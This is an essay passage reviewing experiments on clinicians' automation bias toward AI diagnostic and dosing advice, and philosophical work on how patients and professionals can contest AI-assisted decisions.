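In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the usual benchmark, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what looked like an AI system. The radiologists had to assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the system suggested one. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

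| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

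The researchers made up the suggestions rather than taking them from an AI system. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since two of the BI-RADS categories describe a breast with no worrying findings.

The table also has no column for unaided reading. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If those readers would have got 50% right alone, each kind of suggestion would account for about half of the gap. The study shows that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but we can't tell from it how much accuracy they would lose in an ordinary screening clinic.

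### Mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway

Other experiments do have an unaided comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, including cancers that the AI had missed, with and without AI prompts.

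In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. A second AI system listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses as the conversation went on, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors reached the system's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

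| What clinicians did | Without the advice | With the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers called a falsely marked brain scan unremarkable | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced readers did so | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced readers did so | 63% | 63% |
| Breast-screening readers found a cancer that the AI had missed (median) | 71% | 39% |
| Family doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one | 39% | 56% |

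The last row needs the comparison because unaided doctors made the same mistakes 39% of the time, so the assistant can't be blamed for all of the 56% in assisted consultations. The 17-point difference may be due to automation bias or to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant.

The assistant helped overall. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unaided ones, though the evidence that it improved the doctor's first choice was inconclusive. The unaided doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

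These studies are small. Each group of brain-scan readers contributed only 30 readings of falsely marked scans. The breast-screening researchers also chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation, with 223 health professionals, that had similar results. Wrong advice made participants much less accurate than they were unaided, while right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability of 50% can't rise tenfold).

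The breast-screening result is perhaps the most worrying because a missing mark, unlike a recommendation to discharge, gives the reader nothing to disagree with.

### Physicians who had been on a course

Training in AI may not be enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured automation bias among 44 physicians using ChatGPT, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases. One group could consult error-free suggestions, while the other group's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, and that those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

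The course did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, as Sánchez notes, but the trial can't show whether it did because it included no untrained physicians. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap between the two groups could arise because one had good advice for six cases and the other for only three.

The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. If that holds more widely, some of what researchers call automation bias is just how people take advice when they are unsure, and a ward that replaced the discharge panel with a confident consultant would still have the problem.

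### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The most encouraging results come from Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They built a mock intensive care bay in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed a dose of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI display then recommended doses, and the physician could revise the prescription. For two of the six patients, the researchers made up the recommendation, which was a dangerous overdose or underdose.

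Finally, the physicians said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, but about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would still have gone ahead.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, which also counts physicians who asked for a senior or second opinion. This is a bit high, because some of those who asked about an unsafe dose may not have noticed anything wrong with it. Physicians wanted such an opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice, and in 36% after safe advice. But requests rose to 57% after unsafe advice, so that advice evidently made some physicians uneasy.

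The physicians also had favourable conditions. They had already chosen their own dose, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. The wrong doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them easier to stop. A recommendation 20% too high might have passed more often.

Suppose a real system made 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, where they refused 29% of safe recommendations. They would refuse about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, so fewer than one refusal in seven would prevent a dangerous dose. Many of the other refusals might do no harm, since experts don't agree on the right dose in sepsis and the physician's own choice could be just as good. But a manager reading the override log would see mostly refusals of safe advice,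 and might conclude that physicians should refuse less.

In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the recommendation. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed the dangerous dose.

### Whether explanations expose mistakes

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model in a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, although designers often hope that explanations will reveal a system's errors. The physicians in the intensive-care simulation don't seem to have relied on explanations to notice bad advice. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of them and found that they looked at the AI display 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They didn't look more at the explanations on the display, which included the most influential patient data and a prediction of how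 the dose would affect mortality. They also didn't go back to the chart or the patient to investigate, so they probably noticed the unsafe advice because the recommended dose itself looked wrong.

Sánchez writes that many explanations of a model's predictions are approximations that software computes afterwards, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A clinician who finds such an explanation convincing has therefore learned little about whether the prediction is correct.

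The best evidence that clinicians notice wrong advice comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. Some radiologists worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, including the model's own errors, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

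Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, while the other two formats made no significant difference. The figures on wrong advice don't really support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw little or none. These percentages rest on only four or five cases, and the cases differed between formats. Results were much worse with the ranked list, whose wrong first choice matched the radiologist's answer in 63% of assessments when the accompanying explanation was correct and in 80% when it wasn't.

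The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%), so these radiologists had better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant. But that analysis also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after a different statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy. The explanations may well have helped radiologists use good advice, but there is little sign that they helped them notice when the advice was wrong.

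A plain warning might help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the ChatGPT trial by some of the same researchers, tested 72 physicians with a newer model and again planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of how accurate the advice was. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested the benchmark score and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which of them worked.

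The rating for each case was an average from three other language models. That should work well against planted errors, which did not come from those models. It may work less well against natural errors. If several models learned the same mistaken fact from similar data, the light could turn green for an error they all share, giving the doctor another reason to believe it.

Dratsch made similar suggestions after the mammography study. According to the Radiological Society of North America, he proposed showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system arrives at it, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability could backfire where doctors expect more blame for refusing advice than for following it.

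### Whether experience protects

Very experienced readers lost the least accuracy in the mammography study, and in the brain scan study false marks did not sway the very experienced readers. In intensive care, experience made no significant difference: physicians with at least five years in the specialty stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, and their juniors stopped 79%. The juniors asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. Asking is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it requires an available senior colleague.

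Junior clinicians also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a language model's ten suggested diagnoses, and finally with its reasoning as well. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists didn't. When the model's list left out the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or got worse.

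A hospital that withheld AI advice from junior clinicians to protect them from its errors would deny it to the people it helps most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of detecting collapsed lungs, recommends giving juniors the system with training and oversight. It also found that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when using AI, so senior clinicians can miss such cases without it too.

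AI advice sometimes barely changes the accuracy of clinical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan. A poor scan can therefore produce poor advice, possibly for an operator who isn't equipped to recognise it, though five patients are too few to establish much.

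### Judging before seeing the advice

Eryol suggests that vets write their own list of diagnoses before looking at the system's. This is appealing because once the ward doctor has read "suitable for discharge", she can't look at her patient without that advice in mind. If she has already written "keep in", she at least has to notice that she and the panel disagree.

The evidence that answering before seeing the AI's advice improves decisions is weak. In the trial with a customised GPT-4, the order made no clear difference to physicians' overall scores. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), the journal version, reports that physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. Those who answered first still benefited from the advice,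 as their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But some of them may have become attached to their first answers. The kidney specialists who answered first corrected fewer than half of their wrong diagnoses when GPT-5 offered the right one.

Doctors who commit to a judgment before seeing advice may therefore be less influenced by it, whether it is right or wrong. The trial wasn't designed to determine which effect is larger, because the researchers planted no errors. In the intensive-care simulation and the study of blood diseases, everyone judged first, so neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first. A better test would randomly vary both when participants see the advice and whether it is correct.

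The journal version also reports how much physicians' answers influenced the AI's analysis. When physicians entered their answers first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This influence should be easy to fix, since the software could analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

In one of the two experiments reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making an independent assessment. Their comments suggest that they saw this order as a safeguard against overreliance. Their preference is a fair reason to work this way if accuracy is otherwise equal, but nobody has yet shown that the order protects against overreliance.

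### Worse with wrong advice, better on average

Wrong advice can make doctors less accurate even if the system makes them more accurate overall. Suppose that a doctor is right about 70% of cases alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. If the system is right in a proportion *p* of cases, her accuracy with it, in per cent, is

$$90p + 40(1-p)$$

She does equally well with and without the system when 60% of its advice is right. If half of its advice is wrong, as in an experiment with errors in three of six cases, she gets 65% right and would do better without it. If 95% of its advice is right, she gets 87.5% right. This assumes that the cases the system gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest. The results of experiments with wrong advice are therefore consistent with trials in which patients benefit. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors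 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI support and 40.4% without it.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the doctor is still using her own judgment. If she copied every output of the system that is right 95% of the time, she would be right 95% of the time, which is better than 87.5%. Her patients would do well, but she would catch none of the system's mistakes. Comparing how often she accepts right and wrong advice tells us more. A doctor who copies every output accepts both equally often, whereas the intensive-care physicians let through 71% of the safe recommendations and 17% of the unsafe ones. An experiment that takes an afternoon can't show whether she could still manage without the system after a year of using it.

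Laboratory results become harder to apply as systems improve. A doctor who meets an error in every second or third case has good reason to stay alert, but one whose system is wrong once in 200 cases gets little practice at catching errors and may stop looking. The remaining errors will also tend to be harder for people to see. Doctors could catch a smaller share of a system's errors each year while fewer patients come to harm, because the system makes fewer errors. Most of the language-model experiments used versions of GPT-4 that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence of where current systems fail. They also left out much of what affects the outcome on a ward, including the interruptions that make a doctor miss an error and the later tests or colleagues that may catch it.

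If doctors recorded their own view of some patients before opening the panel, a hospital could use those records to look for automation bias as well as to check the system. The thyroid review recommends comparing the initial decision with the AI's result and the final decision, and counting how often decisions changed from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. This would take many records, because a hospital can't plant dangerous doses in real patients' charts to see who notices. If its system is wrong once in 200 cases, it would have to log about 20,000 decisions to collect 100 errors.

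## Challenging: what makes a decision contestable

Clinicians won't notice every mistake a system makes, and some mistakes are visible only to the person they concern. The woman with endometriosis could probably have spotted her pet's medication in her record, but nobody gave her the chance. The decision wasn't contestable because she had no way to raise a challenge, even though she had grounds for one.

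### Explanation, recourse, complaint and override

Suppose software allocates places in a rehabilitation unit and turns down a 79-year-old patient. Her record still lists a carer who stopped coming in the spring. The hospital tells her daughter that her mother would have got a place if she had no carer at home.

This statement is an *explanation*, and here it happens to reveal the error. But a hospital can explain a decision well and still refuse to reopen it. If the statement is read as *recourse*, or advice on what to change to get a different decision, it implies that a frail woman should get rid of her carer. Because she has no carer, the statement gives her strong grounds for a challenge.

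Someone seeking recourse takes the past decision as correct and focuses on a future one, while someone challenging a decision tries to undo it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse has to involve something a person can change, such as her work experience, whereas a challenge often involves something she can't, such as her race or age. Her relationship with the institution also differs, since an institution facing a challenge may prefer that she never finds the error.

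A *complaint* can end in an apology without changing the decision. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, call a bare right to say "I disagree" empty. An *override* does change the decision, but only a professional can make one, so the daughter has to persuade the doctor, or somebody above the doctor, to do it.

### A narrow account and a broad one

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving decision subjects information on which they can demand that an institution revoke its decision, where "revoke" also covers reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. The information must meet a *triggering standard*, meaning that it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. An *overturn standard* would require enough information to reverse the decision. The lower standard seems right, because the daughter can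 hardly prove her case before a review has begun.

The account is deliberately narrow. Huang and Grote separate challenging a decision from *justification*, the question of whether the hospital should use the software at all, because the two require different information. Justification depends on how the software performs across all patients, and the developer and the hospital have to provide it. A challenge concerns one decision, and the decision subject has to find the error herself.

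Kars Alfrink and colleagues give the broad account in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023). They want systems to stay open to challenge throughout their life, from design to daily use. In a passage that Huang and Grote quote, they say that contestability helps protect people against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust algorithmic decision-making" by making human intervention possible, within a procedure that connects decision subjects to the people who control the system. Patients who object that the hospital measures readmissions and ignores falls at home would be contesting the system in this sense. Huang and Grote would describe these patients as disputing the system's justification.

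The narrow account leaves out most of the cases in which a professional uses AI advice, because Huang and Grote assume that the software decides alone. They admit that this is often unrealistic. If a doctor makes the decision, the patient also needs to know what the doctor did with the score, since a doctor can misuse a good score or make up for a bad one. Taken literally, the definition would also let a decision count as contestable when the daughter has a folder of compelling evidence and no office will accept it. (Huang and Grote treat such offices as a background condition.)

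The broad account includes the office but doesn't specify which facts the daughter needs to bring. A hospital could partly satisfy it by consulting a patients' panel during design, and still refuse to correct her mother's record. A patient facing an AI-assisted judgment needs both the information and someone obliged to respond to it.

### What a patient needs to know

Ploug and Holm work out what information patients need to contest a medical diagnosis. They think patients should be able to contest four aspects of a diagnosis, and they derive thirteen pieces of information that a patient must be able to get.

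| What the patient can contest | What she must be able to learn |
|---|---|
| The use of her data | Which types of data about her the system used, and where they came from |
| Bias | What data the developer trained the system on, who labelled them, and which biases someone has tested for |
| Performance | How well the system performs, how testers measured this, the main inputs behind her diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration |
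| The division of labour | What the system did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible |

The first aspect protects her privacy and guards against harm from wrong data, the second protects her from discrimination, and the other two protect her from harm. If the general information about bias gives her reason to worry, she could also ask the hospital to investigate her own case, for instance by running it again with some details changed.

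On the ward, the daughter might learn that the discharge panel took her mother's living arrangements from a social-care record last updated in March. That would be enough to get the entry about the carer corrected. She might also learn that the doctor opened the panel before examining the patient. That is a fair reason to ask for a review, though it doesn't show that the doctor was wrong.

The thirteen items aren't equally useful. Few patients could act on learning that a developer had tested for sex bias on 40,000 records. Ploug and Holm concede that it makes little sense to contest a diagnosis just because the system might perform poorly, so they add the main inputs, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsideration.

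A clinician has to tell every patient that AI advice played a part in the decision, but the rest of the list only has to be available if the patient contests it. Nobody has to trace the model's calculation step by step, so an opaque system can meet the requirements without any loss of accuracy. Developers do have to keep the information, and hospitals have to train staff to explain it. Ploug and Holm would hold human diagnosticians to comparable requirements, although a request for training data would make little sense for a doctor.

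Ploug and Holm also suggest that credit scoring and criminal justice may need stronger requirements than medicine, because medical decisions must serve the patient, while in those fields the individual's interests compete with those of companies or society. The discharge panel doesn't fit this division well, because a hospital that needs the bed by two o'clock has an interest that conflicts with the patient's. By Ploug and Holm's reasoning, its patients may therefore be entitled to more than the thirteen items.

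### Wrong about the evidence or wrong about the person

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask when an institution ought, by its own principles, to reverse a decision. In one example, a school wants to fail students who cheated in an exam. It can't observe cheating directly, so it uses software to estimate the probability that each student cheated from recorded facts, such as the student's answers, and accuses anyone above a threshold.

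An accusation is *normatively correct* if the student really cheated. It is *epistemically correct* if the true facts about her make cheating probable enough, which in symbols means that

$$p(x) > \tau$$

Here *x* stands for the true values of the facts the software considers, *p(x)* for the real probability that a student with those facts cheated, and *τ* for the threshold. In practice, the school accuses her if

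$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where the hat marks the model's estimate and the tilde marks the facts as someone recorded them. The school can therefore go wrong because the model estimates badly or because the record is false. A decision is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the epistemically correct one, and *normatively contestable* if it differs from the normatively correct one.

In an invented example, a school accuses students of cheating if a model scores them above 0.8. Lena and Omar both score 0.85, so the school accuses both. Omar's record is correct, but the exam platform recorded Lena's time as nine minutes when she took fifty. With the correct time, her score is 0.6. In both cases, the model's estimate is good given the data it received.

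| Accused student | Score on the correct record | Epistemic grounds | Normative grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, if she didn't cheat | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Lena, if she cheated | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Omar, if he didn't cheat | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| Omar, if he cheated | 0.85 | No | No |

Lena can contest the accusation on epistemic grounds whether or not she cheated. Her corrected score of 0.6 means it is still more likely than not that she did, but the school has committed not to accuse anyone with that score.

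If Omar is innocent, he can contest the accusation only on normative grounds. Of every 100 students with a correct score of 0.85, 15 didn't cheat, and he is one of them. The software made no mistake about the evidence. The school accepted this risk when it chose 0.8 as its threshold, and whether it should have is a separate dispute about standards. But its principle is to fail students who cheated, and Omar didn't, so by that principle it should withdraw the accusation.

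Omar knows he didn't cheat, but the only proof he can offer the school is his word. Proof is even harder to get on the ward, because when the panel predicts that a patient won't be readmitted, even the patient can't yet know whether this is true. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a loan applicant who will win the lottery and repay the loan, although all the evidence counts against him when he applies. Refusing him is normatively incorrect, but nobody could show this at the time.

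### Why a counterfactual explanation isn't enough

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change in the facts that would have produced a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 dollars more". Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and many researchers hoped they would help people contest decisions.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records and looked for the rejected applicant who had come closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 1,382. It seems absurd that someone can become creditworthy by asking for more money. (The model was deliberately crude. It was right about 68% of applicants, and since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, a bank that approved everyone would have done slightly better.)

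If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may have been approving the request for 1,382. The explanation reveals only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *somewhere contestability*. Most models make errors somewhere, so the bank has no reason yet to reverse this decision. The argument also assumes that similar cases deserve the same answer, yet a bank may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

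Two other common kinds of explanation have the same limitation. LIME estimates how each fact pushes the model's output up or down for people similar to the applicant, and Anchors finds a few facts that almost guarantee the same decision for such people. A result that defies common sense can reveal an error in how the model treats similar people, but it can't show that the decision about the applicant was wrong.

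Huang and Grote are more hopeful about cases of discrimination. If a rejected applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, he has good grounds for demanding a review. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set discrimination aside to concentrate on accuracy. The applicant objects that the employer used a fact it had no right to use, and his objection holds even if the employer's prediction about him was right.

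The right counterfactual is hard to get because many are true of the same decision. An employer can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a PhD would have got them the job, but that doesn't help them challenge the decision. Applicants also cannot rule out discrimination by checking one characteristic at a time. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same CV. With three such characteristics, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten, there are 1,023.

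She may also need expert knowledge to see what an explanation implies. Huang and Grote invent a case in which a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and wouldn't do so if he weren't vegan. The reasoning is plausible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. To use the explanation, he has to know what low iron does, that the model infers low iron from his diet, and that his illness has the opposite effect on his iron levels.

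Patients often want to know other things. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions a patient might reasonably ask, such as what the AI advised, why the doctor followed it, and who developed the system. They trace such questions to three kinds of puzzlement. A patient may want to know how certain the diagnosis is, may be surprised by it, or may suspect that something went wrong. A patient who suspects an error wants to contest the diagnosis, but an account of which facts usually affect the model's output will seldom help her. It can help by luck, for instance if the doctor says that the model relies heavily on a test the patient knows she never had.

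### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

*Incorrect feature values* are the simplest case. Lena needs to see what the school recorded about her and to run the software again with the right exam time. This works only if everyone accepts the model's output for the corrected data, but a school that relied on the model to accuse her has little ground to object. Huang and Grote reach a similar view using an example in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its record of her debts is wrong. She might happen to receive the counterfactual that exposes the mistake, but it would be much easier for the bank to show her the file.

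*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models give different results for the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. If a developer trained the school's software 100 times, 70 versions might flag a student and 30 might not, although all 100 performed equally well in tests. Either 30 or 70 of the versions are wrong, depending on whether the facts support flagging her, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

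Freiesleben and colleagues count this among the evidence that can warrant reversal, but it seems better suited to triggering a review. The 30% is an error rate for the training procedure, not the probability that this accusation is wrong. If the facts support the accusation, the school's version was right and the 30 that gave a different result were wrong. Agreement among all 100 wouldn't prove much either, since they were trained on the same data. Still, a school has a poor case for punishing a student on the software's output alone if a different random starting number would have cleared her.

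Omar needs *overruling evidence*. He can show the school his drafts, handwritten notes and the file's version history, none of which the software considered. If this evidence lowers the probability of cheating to 0.1, the accusation was correct given the original facts but is incorrect given all of them. This turns a normative objection he couldn't prove into an epistemic one he can. The doctor who has watched her patient struggle out of a chair offers the same kind of evidence, provided the score didn't already include it.

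Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they take extra evidence into account. The result holds at a threshold of 0.5 but can fail at 0.8. For example, the school might accuse 100 students who all score 0.85, 15 of whom are innocent, and then ask everyone for drafts. The 50 who have none all cheated. The other 50 have some, which lowers their probability of having cheated to 0.7, so the school clears them, although 35 of them cheated. It now makes 35 wrong decisions instead of 15, but it no longer accuses anyone who is innocent. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed cheat. By that measure, the harm has fallen from 60 to 35, so the school still has reason to consider the extra evidence.

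No model exists for most evidence of this kind, so Omar has to explain to a person why his drafts matter, and the two have to negotiate. An equally innocent student who wrote his answer in one go and kept no notes has no such evidence to offer.

### Professionals who challenge the system

Professionals can challenge a system as well as override it. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Daniel Kluttz, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan argue that contestability can promote responsible use of algorithms in the professions, because it lets experts question and correct a system while they use it. Ploug and Holm discuss the paper as part of a literature on *contestability by design*, where the aim is an ongoing reasoning process that involves both professionals and software.

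The most concrete suggestions they report come from a 2017 paper on machine learning in mental health by Tad Hirsch and colleagues. Developers should introduce a system in stages and reward expert users for feedback that makes it more accurate. Users should be able to break a summary score into its parts, trace it down to the data, and record their disagreement with the system.

An override affects one patient, but a successful challenge of this kind changes the system's recommendations for many later patients. On the ward, the doctor could click on the 6% figure, see that it was calculated on the assumption that the patient has a carer at home, and report that the social-care feed is out of date. The hospital would then have to investigate the feed.

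Recording disagreement achieves little by itself. The pharmacist whose comments disappear into a file can already record her disagreement, and some of the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed feared that clicking a feedback button could count against them in court. Someone has to read the comments, decide which are right and reply. The comments need checking because experts are sometimes wrong, and a developer who retrained a system on every override would build in their mistakes along with their insights.

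Some clinicians never see the system they might want to question. In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, Holm and Ploug (2024) point out that doctors routinely rely on pathology and scan reports, and may have no easy way to discuss a report with whoever produced it. If software helped write the report, the treating doctor may need an explanation more than the patient does.

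Contestability by design also does not directly help the patient. Even if clinicians can examine and correct a system, the daughter may have no way to challenge the entry about the carer unless a clinician takes up her objection.

### When the categories are the problem

People can win every individual challenge without changing the system's categories. *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) bases this objection on Kristie Dotson's idea of *contributory injustice*. This injustice occurs when people rely on prejudiced shared concepts and choose to ignore alternatives, in ways that systematically exclude and harm others. It differs from Fricker's testimonial injustice, in which the hearer doubts the speaker's word, because the hearer may believe everything the speaker says and still interpret it using concepts that don't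 fit.

Hardalupas gives the example of long COVID. Patients reported symptoms that lasted for months, and their doctors couldn't help because medicine had no category for a COVID infection with such lasting effects. The patients collected their own evidence and named the condition. Hardalupas expects AI to make this sort of change harder through *epistemic calcification*, in which an institution's way of understanding a problem becomes difficult to change because it is built into the institution's systems.

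In prognosis, American hospitals used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used future health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because hospitals spend less on Black patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered this, calculated in 2019 that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those flagged for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

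A sick patient with low past costs would have struggled to contest her score, because her record was correct and the model may have predicted her costs very well. By Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions, she has normative grounds if the hospital maintains its declared aim of finding the neediest patients. If the hospital says it always meant to find the costliest patients, she has no grounds of either kind and can only challenge that aim.

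On diagnosis, Hardalupas draws on a study by Os Keyes of research on AI tools for detecting autism. The researchers Keyes studied described autistic people as socially abnormal and lacking in self-understanding, and gave more weight to carers and clinicians than to autistic people themselves. If a tool built on this work applied its criteria to someone without error, that person could contest the result only by contesting the criteria, which appeal forms don't provide for.

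One reply is to let patients adjust the system's values, as the ethicist Rosalind McDougall has proposed. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how far they extended life, although some patients care more about other things. Hardalupas answers that quality of life means something different to each patient and is hard to put into numbers. The proposal also addresses only patients' preferences, while the complaint is that medicine ignores their knowledge. Another reply is that clinicians can supply the flexibility the system lacks. Sometimes they can, but they may also share the prejudice, defer to the software or start to think in its categories. Hardalupas offers no clear solution.

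The objection shows that individual appeals are not enough. It is less clear that software makes categories harder to change than paper forms or medical training do. Hardalupas's examples of calcification include a national census, which does not need AI. The risk score is even some evidence that software makes categories easier to change, because Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a label combining health with costs would remove 84% of the bias. Few reforms of doctors' habits could be expected to do as much. Rejecting an alternative is also not always an injustice, since some ways of understanding an illness are mistaken, and Dotson's definition requires that the dominant concepts be prejudiced.

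Individual challenges can also help to expose a bad category if someone records and compares them. One patient who says she is sicker than her score indicates may be an exception, but if two hundred patients say so, and most of them are Black, the hospital has reason to examine what the score measures. The broad account of contestability is needed here because the hospital must be willing to hear objections to the system as well as to single decisions.

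### Who can afford to challenge

Contesting a decision takes time, knowledge and confidence, and the people bad decisions hurt most may have the least of these. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over software that used personality tests to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Besides knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview, Behm had to connect the score with his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant with the same illness and score might not.

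Holm and Ploug's work suggests a partial reply, that contestability is an option and not a duty. They compare patients to car owners, who can ask a mechanic to explain a repair but are free to drop the car off and collect it later without asking. This answers the worry that patients will have to argue about their own care, but it doesn't help those who want to object and can't. If a system wrongly refuses 50 well-connected patients and 50 isolated ones, and 30 of the well-connected patients and 5 of the isolated ones challenge it successfully, the number of errors falls from 100 to 65, but they are no longer evenly split, because 45 of them fall on isolated patients.

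Huang and Grote would let people query the model several times with changes of their own choosing, so that the institution can't pick the explanation that suits it. They would also provide *case workers* who know the law, the subject and the model. A case worker could point out things a person hadn't thought to ask about, such as the personality test in Behm's case. Queries would have to be limited, because an unlimited number might let someone copy the model or infer private data. Huang and Grote haven't tested this proposal, and they warn that people who are already advantaged may be best at using this knowledge to game the system.

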